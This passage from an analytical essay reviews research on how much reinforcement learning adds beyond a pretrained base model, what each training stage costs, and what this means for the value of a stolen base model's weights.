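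Guessing could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues dropped the problems that a model could occasionally get right without working, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves still crossed. They also read the working behind the rarest successes. For the hardest problems that the base model solved, they found sound reasoning in five of the six cases they could judge, compared with four of six for the RL version. These samples are small, but the programming results support them, because a program is unlikely to pass a set of software tests by luck.

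The group also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself, using RL on 2,000 competition problems. It tracked accuracy on those problems, on 821 new problems from the same collection, and on the easier MATH500 set. The scores below are percentages.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
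| Base | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, RL had more than doubled pass@1 but hardly changed pass@256, which was slightly lower on the new problems and slightly higher on MATH500. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results, and three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base's pass@256 on the new problems. After a short run, then, the base is better described as matching the RL version at large k than as beating it. The loss at large k is clear only after 450 steps. By then pass@1 had risen another 16 points on the training problems but only three on the new ones, which suggests that the model was overfitting to a small training set. Some of the narrowing may be due to this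 overfitting rather than to RL itself.

Yue and colleagues offer a plausible reason why RL stays so close to the base model. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts, but nearly all those far from what it already tends to write are nonsense and score zero, so it is almost never rewarded for something new. They leave open whether much longer training would change this. They suggest that better exploration might, as might tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and sees the results.

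Distillation did improve the model beyond its base. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers written by R1, and the resulting model beat its base at both small and large k. A thief with a base model and access to a stronger model's answers could therefore train the base to do more than it already can. If the stolen base is the best in the world, the obvious teacher is the finished model that the developer built from it and sells access to, but the thief would get only as much of that model's reasoning as customers can see.

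If these results hold for frontier models, they favour the base model wherever answers are easy to check. The thief gets nearly all the problem-solving range of the RL version, perhaps slightly more, but needs more computing to use it. Where answers are hard to check, most of the model's usefulness comes from the reliability that RL adds, so the base model is worth much less until someone trains it further.

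There may be a partial way around the need for a checker. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du left the base model's weights alone and changed how they drew answers from it. They sample each complete answer $y$ in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the base model gives it and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This differs from making the model choose likelier tokens one at a time, because a likely next word can lead into a poor solution. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. Karan and Du report that single answers drawn this way come close to those of RL-trained models in mathematics, programming and science, and sometimes beat them, but the model has to write far more text for each answer.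 A thief who used this method could skip some of the work of post-training, including building RL environments, but would pay more to run the model.

### A chess model whose whole training is known

In studies of ordinary language models, it is hard to say whether anything RL brought out was new, because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training chess models from scratch. The models read and write only moves, in a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and a chess engine can judge every move.

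Training followed the same order as a commercial model's. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, learned to predict the next token in human chess games from Lichess. The largest runs used about 52 billion tokens.

To make SFT examples whose reasoning consists of moves, the researchers had a pretrained 200-million-parameter model propose several continuations for each puzzle. They wrote these out one after another as a train of thought and added the best one as the answer. They then ran RL using GRPO with groups of eight attempts, scoring each attempt 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

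RL takes a lot of compute, so Shen and colleagues limited their main set of RL runs to models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights. They started from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, and tested the resulting models on puzzles sorted by difficulty.

RL raised pass@1 substantially across the runs. For the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 also rose, quickly at first and then more slowly, but for the larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell a little. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did. To this extent, the chess results match what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

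Because a chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability the model gave each one before and after RL. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and RL made it more likely. On hard puzzles, RL was more likely than on easy ones to raise a correct move from below 5% into the top three. It was also more likely to strengthen a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move remained unlikely. The researchers attribute the flat pass@16 to these gains and losses partly offsetting each other.

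In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves but left the right one unlikely. After 750 steps of RL, the right move was the most likely, though one wrong move still had a considerable share of the probability.

They also tested whether RL only sharpens probabilities, as Karan and Du's sampling does. If so, raising all the pre-RL probabilities to a single power $\alpha$ would reproduce the post-RL ones. The best value after 750 steps was 1.35, so RL did sharpen the model on average, but sharpening explained only about 17% of the overall change. The best $\alpha$ also varied widely between positions. Someone who sharpened a stolen model through sampling alone would miss much of what RL does, at least in chess.

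Whether RL added ability here depends on how rare a correct move has to be before it counts as missing. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time, so by Yue and colleagues' measure the model can already find it. But a puzzle often needs several moves in a row. If it takes three moves at 4% each, the model finds the whole solution about once in 15,600 attempts. If RL raises each move to 50%, the model finds it once in eight. RL has then made a practically impossible puzzle easy without adding any new move. This seems to me the best way to reconcile the two sets of findings. It also means that the longer a task is, the less it helps a thief that the base model could in principle complete it.

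Shen and colleagues measured RL's effect starting from the model after SFT, not from the base model, which complicates the comparison. SFT had already made the model consider a wider range of moves. For the two smaller models, the example reasoning came from a larger model, and a chess engine could pick the answers. A thief with only the base model would need a similar source of good examples before RL could have the same effect.

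### Predicting the result of RL from the base

Shen and colleagues fitted one formula to all 36 runs. If a model has $N$ weights, pretraining on $T$ tokens, and an amount $C_{\text{RL}}$ of computing for RL, its pass@1 afterwards is approximately

$$R(C_{\text{RL}},N,T)=f\big(L(N,T)\big)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts moves in games it has not seen. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute, $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The second term is zero when a run uses exactly that much, so $f$ is the score at $C_{\text{ref}}$ and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

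The first function depends only on the loss. With the fitted values, for puzzles of medium difficulty, it is

$$f(L)\approx 0.031+130\,e^{-12.85L}.$$

A base with a loss of 0.50 would reach about 24% after the reference amount of RL, and a base with a loss of 0.45 would reach about 43%. Based on a separate, looser fit to the scores before RL, the same two models would start at roughly 10% and 17%. The better base's lead would therefore grow from about seven points to about 19. If language models behave similarly, comparing two bases before RL understates how much more a thief could eventually get from the better one.

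The second function is

$$g(N,T)=\alpha_g+\beta_g\log_{10}T+\gamma_g\log_{10}N.$$

The fitted $\beta_g$ of about 0.017 means that pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Larger models also gain more from RL, but this effect is smaller. A thief with a long-pretrained base would start from a higher score and gain more from the same amount of RL compute.

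The formula is a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, which can't hold indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Earlier work had found that RL gains follow an S-shaped curve, and the line approximates its middle. Only the 20-million-weight runs were long enough to estimate where the curve levels off. Across ten checkpoints of that size, the estimated accuracy ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and checkpoints with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings. The models had the same architecture and post-training recipe, so the fourfold spread comes from pretraining. I think this is the study's most direct evidence that the base model limits what RL can achieve.

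Shen and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-weight model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. RL on a barely pretrained model achieved little, while further pretraining brought diminishing returns once the model was good. Using the formula, they estimated the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-weight model and 28% for a 680-million-weight one. If the trend continued, a thief who took only the base model would miss a larger share of the computing in a large project than in a small one. Even when RL takes 32%, pretraining accounts for about two thirds of the computing. These shares count arithmetic operations, and the researchers warn that the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time in the two stages.

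To test whether this holds outside chess, they pretrained a language model with about 1 billion weights on text that was 70% mathematical, using the OLMo-2 design from the Allen Institute for AI. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and ran RL on about 25,000 problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining again improved faster. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model size, so the experiment can't confirm the part of the formula that concerns size. They also reported only pass@1, so the experiment doesn't help settle whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve.

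### When training goes beyond the base

Another controlled experiment found conditions under which pass@k does rise. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights on computer-generated arithmetic stories. (This Yue is Xiang Yue; Yang Yue led the pass@k study.) The number of arithmetic operations set each story's difficulty, and pretraining covered stories with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

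RL raised pass@1 on problems within the pretraining range but did not change pass@128. On longer problems, the effect depended on how hard the RL training problems were. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL on problems that were too easy or much too hard worked much less well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies disagreed because they had tested different levels of difficulty. Mathematics and programming are common in the pretraining data of ordinary models, so RL can add little on standard tests.

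The choice of RL problems is therefore valuable in its own right. A developer who has worked out which tasks lie just beyond what a particular base model can do has knowledge that a thief doesn't get by stealing the base model's weights. The thief could filter for such tasks, much as Chen and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-32B, but would need a large collection of problems to start with.

A second experiment tested what RL can do with a subject that pretraining barely covered. In pretraining, the models saw problems of all lengths set in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems set in a second kind. RL then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it, RL failed to carry the skill over. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. So RL could teach the models to combine what they already knew into much longer solutions,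 but only if pretraining had included enough simple examples.

A frontier base model's pretraining data probably covered the elements of almost every subject, so a thief would have plenty to combine with RL. But if the developer removed a dangerous subject from that data, the thief probably couldn't restore it with RL alone and would have to find suitable text and continue pretraining. The 1% figure shouldn't be applied to real models, because 1% of V3-Base's pretraining data would be 148 billion tokens, far more than most specialised subjects can have had.

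Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with RL, using the same amount of compute for each. Their mid-training continued next-token prediction on the problems with 11 to 14 operations. A mixture of mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Single-attempt accuracy at 11 to 14 operations was best with mostly mid-training and a little RL, but a larger share of RL worked better at 15 to 20. A base model taken after mid-training would therefore be worth more to a thief than one taken before it, especially if the mid-training data resembled the tasks the thief cares about. Developers call both models "base", so it may not be possible to tell from a stolen file's name which one it is.

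### A theoretical reason to doubt a steadily rising RL share

Shen and colleagues' chess models suggest that RL should take a larger share of larger budgets. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result, using a model simple enough to analyse with equations. It represents pretraining as a linear network that learns which features of its input carry information. A single-layer classifier then uses those features to make a sequence of $T$ yes-or-no decisions. In SFT, the classifier gets a label after every decision, though some labels are wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only if all $T$ decisions are right.

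If a reward requires $T$ correct decisions and each is right with probability $P$, the reward comes with probability $P^T$. For 12 decisions, a classifier that guesses between two options earns a reward once in 4,096 sequences, while one that is right 80% of the time earns a reward about once in 15. This is why RL from scratch begins with a long period of almost no progress, and why some SFT beforehand helps so much. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 language model on school mathematics problems. RL alone stayed near zero at first, while models given some SFT first improved quickly.

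Optimising all three stages together gave pretraining the largest share of the budget. The best share for RL rose at first as the budget grew, then fell. In the paper's model, longer SFT both gets RL started and improves the accuracy that RL eventually reaches, so at large budgets it is better to move compute back to SFT. Noisier SFT labels shift the best split toward RL.

This finding conflicts less with the chess study than it seems to. Shen and colleagues used one fixed SFT recipe and asked only how to divide computing between pretraining and RL, so their experiment couldn't show SFT becoming a better use of computing than RL. Both studies find that a better base model makes RL more worthwhile. The disagreement is about which form of post-training should get more computing when the budget is large. A thief with a base model might be able to replace a lot of RL with good worked examples.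 But Patel and colleagues leave the cost of obtaining good labels out of their budget, and a thief may find examples harder to get than computing.

Their model also limits what post-training can do. Whatever post-training follows, the lowest possible error shrinks with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. This limit depends on the assumption that the pretrained features stay frozen during SFT and RL, whereas real post-training can change every weight. The mathematics therefore shows what follows if the base model sets a ceiling, but it can't be evidence that such a ceiling exists.

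In an extension of the model, RL that trained it to combine some of its pretrained skills only mildly weakened the skills it didn't use. This result is more favourable to the post-trained model. If it holds for language models, someone who steals a post-trained model for another purpose can still build on most of what the base model knew. The losses Yue and colleagues measured were also modest, though they were on the same kind of problem that the RL had trained.

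### How much small models can say about frontier ones

The largest chess model to undergo RL had 680 million weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about 4,000 times as many. Shen and colleagues' own checks give reason for caution when extrapolating across even much smaller differences in size. When they predicted one of the three smaller sizes from the others, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. When they predicted the largest, which was only about three times the size of the next one down, the error was 4.8 points.

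They say that their numbers describe a controlled setting and are not predictions for language models. In chess, every move can be judged exactly and reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the world. I would therefore give little weight to the 32% share for RL, or to Zhang and colleagues' 1% threshold, when judging a frontier model. I trust the direction of the main effect more, because it recurs in quite different settings. Better pretraining led to better results after RL in chess and in the mathematics model, and DeepSeek's results are consistent with this, since RL took V3-Base much further than it took Qwen2.5-32B.

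The claim that RL does not widen the range of problems a model can solve is the one most likely to weaken at the frontier. The evidence for it comes mainly from short problems of familiar kinds, with modest amounts of RL. Leading laboratories now train models on long tasks that involve using tools and seeing the results. If a base model rarely takes the right step, it is far less likely to get fifty such steps right in a row than three. When Anysphere trained its coding model Composer 2 by RL, the best of several attempts improved along with the average, which is some evidence that RL can widen the range.

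### Kimi K3 and the case for a larger base

Moonshot, a developer trying to catch up with its competitors, argued in its July 2026 report on Kimi K3 that developers of open models had been refining post-training on bases of similar size, and that they would stay behind the leading closed models unless the base grew. On this view, post-training still helps, but everyone can do it to a similar standard, so the size and quality of the base decide who leads. This is close to the strongest case for stealing a base, because the theft would give a company with good post-training the larger model it had too few chips to pretrain.

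K3's results are consistent with the argument. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), K3 has about four times as many weights as R1 and was very near the frontier at release. It ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. But Moonshot had just paid for a much larger base, so it had a strong incentive to present size as the answer. New models also normally come with new data and new post-training, so one release can't isolate the effect of scale.

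Scores for other open models suggest that refinement can still produce gains. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Moonshot's K3 leads with 157.4, which is 6.3 points above the company's earlier Kimi K2.6 at 151.1. DeepSeek's V4 Pro rose 6.2 points, from 149.1 in its original version to 155.3 in the version labelled 0813, which is 2.1 points behind K3. If the label has its usual meaning, DeepSeek kept the model the same size and changed its later training, and gained almost as much as Moonshot did from K2.6 to K3.

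On the same list, K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B each solved 28 of 30 AIME problems, although Qwen, by its name, has about a hundredth as many weights. Their scores match partly because both are close to the maximum. On the broader index, K3 is eight points ahead. A thief who wanted a model for well-defined problems with checkable answers could probably do without a stolen base, since small free models now solve such problems well. A very large base is more likely to show its advantage in work that draws on wide knowledge, where RL training is also harder because answers are harder to check automatically.

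## How reasoning training changed what each stage costs

Someone who steals a base model instead of the finished one still has to pay for post-training. When DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, that cost was tiny. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800 chip, these stages cost $5.33 million, $238,000 and $10,000.

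Reasoning training changed the proportions within weeks. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 198 hours on 512 chips for R1-Zero, about 80 hours on the same chips for R1, and 5,000 GPU-hours for producing the supervised examples. The total is

$$512\times198+512\times80+5{,}000\approx147{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours},$$

or about $295,000 at the same price. R1-Zero belongs in the sum because DeepSeek used its solutions to train R1. V3 and R1 share a base, but post-training cost 0.2% as much as that base for V3 and 5.3% for R1.

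Both totals are incomplete. DeepSeek's figure for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs, and its engineers tested R1's method on a 30-billion-weight model before using it on the large one. V3's post-training also used answers from a model in the R1 series, and 5,000 GPU-hours are very unlikely to have covered that model's training.

### Post-training as a share of pretraining

DeepSeek went further the next year. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly to too little computing in post-training, and puts DeepSeek's own post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Ten percent of V3's original pretraining run would be about 270,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000. Much of this computing went into models that DeepSeek did not release. DeepSeek trained six specialist models from the same base, each with a large RL run in a different field,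 such as mathematics, programming or web search. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. Training on these examples left it only slightly weaker than the specialists, and a last round of RL closed the gap.

The fullest accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the institute's 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining, including mid-training and training on long texts, took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. After releasing the model, the institute continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, using 113,000 GPU-hours, or about 11% of what pretraining had used.

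Post-training took nine days partly because the team ran each stage several times. For supervised fine-tuning, it trained four versions at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, to find the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Ettinger and colleagues say the theory of post-training, especially RL, is less developed than that of pretraining, so they have to find good settings for each base by experiment. Testing also took longer than in pretraining because reasoning models write long answers. Crashes and instability took up at least a day of RL time. Anyone who post-trains a stolen base would also have to search for good settings, and the developer's settings for an older base might not help much.

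For the closed laboratories, we have only outside estimates and one public claim. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put post-training at about 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They think Google spent more on Gemini 3, but still little compared with other laboratories. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, suggests that RL added roughly 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, and uses 10% as an example for OpenAI's o3. He also describes a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, in which the RL bar looks about as large as the pretraining bar.

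The table lists these figures by model release date, except for Qwen, which is listed by the date of the estimate. "Disclosed" means the developer published the share or the numbers behind it, "estimated" means an outsider worked it out, and "claimed" means the developer asserted it without numbers anyone can check.

| Date | Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
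| Sept. 2024 | OpenAI o1 | about 1% (RL only) | compute | Estimated |
| Dec. 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| Jan. 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3% | GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| Mar. 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | under 5% | compute | Estimated |
| Apr. 2025 | OpenAI o3 | about 10% (RL only) | compute | Estimated, as an example |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 100% (RL only) | compute | Claimed |
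| Nov. 2025 | Olmo 3 Think 32B | 19% | days elapsed | Disclosed |
| Dec. 2025 | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | a further 11% | GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| Dec. 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | cost | Disclosed |
| Jan. 2026 | Qwen | about 5% | compute | Estimated |

Post-training's share clearly rose, and at DeepSeek it rose by a factor of more than 50 in a year. The claim that post-training has caught up with pretraining is based on one chart from one company. Ord himself thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point but had not quite reached it. All the disclosed figures come from developers of open models, which may spend less on post-training than the leading closed laboratories. Even the newest figures predate the much larger models of 2026.

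Post-training can take up a larger share of the training cost without becoming more expensive, because pretraining can shrink. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, illustrates this with round numbers. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training, say $200 million and $2 million. By Epoch AI's estimate, the new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Pretraining would then cost $20 million and post-training would still cost $2 million, so post-training would rise from 1% of the pretraining cost to 10%.

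The absolute cost varies even more than the share. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collects the costs of several small projects. DeepScaleR, a small model that got its reasoning ability from DeepSeek's model and then from further RL, reportedly took 3,800 hours on older A100 chips and cost about $4,500. Open-RS3 took 96 hours on a still cheaper chip. R1-Zero's RL cost about 45 times as much as DeepScaleR's. A published RL budget therefore means little without the model's size and the length of its answers, and budgets for small models greatly understate the cost of RL on a stolen frontier base.

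### How to count reinforcement learning compute

The table mixes units because a training run can be measured in arithmetic operations or in hours of chip time, which is what a developer or thief has to pay for. The two measures track each other fairly closely in pretraining but can diverge a lot in RL.

To read or write one token, a network does about two operations for each weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from a token takes about six, because the algorithm also has to work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. Pretraining on $T$ tokens with $N$ weights in use therefore takes about $6NT$ operations. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, so its pretraining took

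$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}.$$

In RL the model has to write the text before it can learn from it. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the total into

$$C_{\text{total}}=C_{\text{search}}+C_{\text{learning}}+C_{\text{reward}},$$

where the terms stand for generating answers, updating the weights and scoring. If a simple program does the scoring and the model learns once from everything it writes, generation takes two operations in every eight, or a quarter. Its share grows if the engineers discard many of the answers.

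Generation takes up far more of the time, however. When a model learns from a finished answer, the chips process thousands of tokens together. When it writes one, each token has to wait for the one before, and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Engineers express this as utilization, the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Ettinger and colleagues reached 41% in pretraining their 32-billion-weight model. If a chip learns at 25% utilization and writes at 5%, then the relative times for an average token are

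$$\frac{2}{0.05}=40\ \text{for writing}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{6}{0.25}=24\ \text{for learning}.$$

Writing accounts for a quarter of the operations in this example but 62.5% of the chip time, and utilization over the whole run is $8/64$, or 12.5%. The 5% utilization for writing is an assumption, but the result is close to what analysts use.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, convert operations into dollars with the formula

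$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilization}\times3600}\times\text{price per GPU-hour}.$$

They take the peak speed of an H800 as $9.89\times10^{14}$ operations a second. For utilization, they assume 0.15 to 0.35 in pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 in RL. The midpoints are 0.25 and 0.125. A run of $10^{24}$ operations would then take 1.12 million GPU-hours as pretraining and 2.25 million as RL. At $2 an hour, the first costs about $2.2 million and the second about $4.5 million, so the same arithmetic costs twice as much in RL:

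$$\frac{0.25}{0.125}=2.$$

The true ratio may well be higher. The main text of the analysis gives the range of 0.05 to 0.20, but its appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10 for RL. The midpoint of the appendix range is 0.055, which makes RL about 4.5 times as expensive per operation. The appendix also treats the ends of its range as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a skewed (log-normal) distribution, which has a median of about 0.03. Using medians for both stages gives a ratio of around seven. Better software should narrow the gap over time. Ettinger and colleagues report that their improvements made RL training four times as fast.

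A developer who uses 10% as many operations for RL as for pretraining is therefore probably spending at least 20% as much money on RL. At this rate, the 32% of operations that the chess study gave to RL at its largest budgets would be nearly half the cost. A share measured in GPU-hours, like R1's 5.3%, needs no correction because it already includes the idle time.

Even an accurate figure for a run's total compute is a poor guide to what the run achieved. Wilhelm and Kao held the total fixed and varied how much of it went to updating the model, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems. When a simple program scored the answers, the runs with the highest reward used about 72% of their operations to update the model. When a second neural network scored them, the share fell to about 44%, partly because the scorer used some of the compute. The best split also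 depended on the model's size and the test the researchers used to judge it. These runs used only two short answers per problem and trained a small set of added weights, so the percentages won't carry over to a frontier model. But an outsider who learned only that a laboratory had used 10% of its compute for RL would still be far from able to repeat the run.

### One base model behind 18 months of products

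OpenAI may be the clearest case of spending moving from pretraining to post-training. Kourabi and Patel write that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and that every gain in its main models over 18 months came from post-training and more RL.

Kourabi and Patel state as fact that GPT-5 uses the same base model as GPT-4o, but they name no source, so this should be read as a claim by well-connected analysts. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. That supports the idea of an older or smaller base, but doesn't show that it was GPT-4o's. The base may also have changed since 2024. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI feeds data from its various training programmes back into mid-training, which improves its models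 across the board. If so, the checkpoint from which OpenAI made GPT-5 had probably learned things that the original 2024 base had not.

If the claim is broadly right, a thief who copied the base in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, would have held the starting point of every OpenAI flagship model up to the end of 2025. The base would also have become more valuable for a while after the theft. At the time, nobody outside the leading laboratories had a proven way to turn such a base into a reasoning model. Eight months later DeepSeek published one, and the thief could have applied it to a base that was still good enough for OpenAI's best products.

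The same history supports the opposite conclusion. Without further training, that base would have matched none of the products OpenAI made from it. To keep up, the thief would have had to repeat 18 months of post-training by one of the richest laboratories in the world, using public methods that arrived later and on a smaller scale. Somebody who instead copied GPT-5 in August 2025 would have had the results of all that work in one file. The value of the stolen base therefore depended on the thief's ability to do the training.

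OpenAI also had a more expensive base and did not build on it. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was its attempt at a much larger pretraining run, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI, with rivals overtaking it in programming, did not have the time or chips for the experiments needed to give a model that size the new reasoning training. A thief who chose the checkpoint that cost the most to train would have taken GPT-4.5's base and then needed to run the same experiments with fewer chips.

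This period of reuse may have been an exception. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google were gaining from larger pretraining runs all along. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the interruption to temporary causes: companies had to wait for data centres big enough for larger runs, and researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI likewise predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Moonshot's decision to pretrain a much larger base for Kimi K3 in 2026 fits that forecast. When developers replace their bases more often, a stolen base goes out of date sooner, so a thief has less time to catch up on the post-training.

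### Ord's argument that RL gains little per unit of compute

Whether RL's share keeps growing depends on how much the extra computing improves models. Ord argues that it improves them remarkably little, and that RL looked efficient only because laboratories started with very little RL computing.

His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. One varies the compute used for RL, and the other varies the compute used for inference, the work of answering a question, which grows as the model writes longer chains of reasoning. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases, and going from 20% to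 80% by RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's graph for o3 shows a similar rise, from about 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase.

By this rule, ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. Ord checked the rule against later models. He assumed o3 had about ten times the RL of o1, and o3 did about as well as o1 while using a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on a programming test and a science test.

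The cost of each tenfold step depends on where it starts. If RL is 1% of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by about 9%:

$$\frac{1+0.1}{1+0.01}\approx1.09.$$

Once RL equals pretraining, as xAI's chart implies for Grok 4, the next step multiplies the bill by

$$\frac{1+10}{1+1}=5.5.$$

After that, each tenfold step costs nearly ten times as much in total. Ord combines his rule with earlier estimates that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more inference, and estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL. He calculates that for every chip xAI used on Grok 4, it would need five new data centres the size of the one that trained it, along with five years of the world's electricity. He concludes that cheap gains from RL will end after perhaps one more tenfold step, and that further progress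 will have to come mostly from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

Ord offers an explanation for the poor returns in a companion essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token tells the model something. There are about 100,000 possible tokens, so a token carries at most about 16 bits of information, and perhaps three once the model has learned to predict most of the text. An RL attempt that a program marks right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long it is. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

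$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.34 when one attempt in 16 succeeds. With reasoning chains of over 10,000 tokens, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. With a software task that takes a million tokens, it is less than a millionth.

By a rough estimate from DeepSeek's figures, pretraining V3 provided over 300,000 times as much information per GPU-hour as training R1-Zero. At three bits a token, V3's pretraining provided about 44 trillion bits, or 17 million per GPU-hour. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, each marked right or wrong, provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 52 per GPU-hour. Yet R1-Zero's large gain on AIME came from little more than those few million bits.

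As Ord concedes, the comparison shows why information and usefulness differ. His numbers are ceilings on what a model could learn, and in pretraining a model may learn much less than the ceiling. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website is almost useless. Partial credit could also raise the ceiling for RL. Ord's best guess is that RL's shortage of information limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. RL makes the model very good at the subjects the developer chose but improves it less elsewhere than pretraining used to. R1-Zero, which is excellent at mathematics but poor at code editing, is consistent with that. On this view, the value of the post-training in a stolen file depends on whether the thief wants the same things from the model as the developer's customers do.

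### Epoch AI's reply

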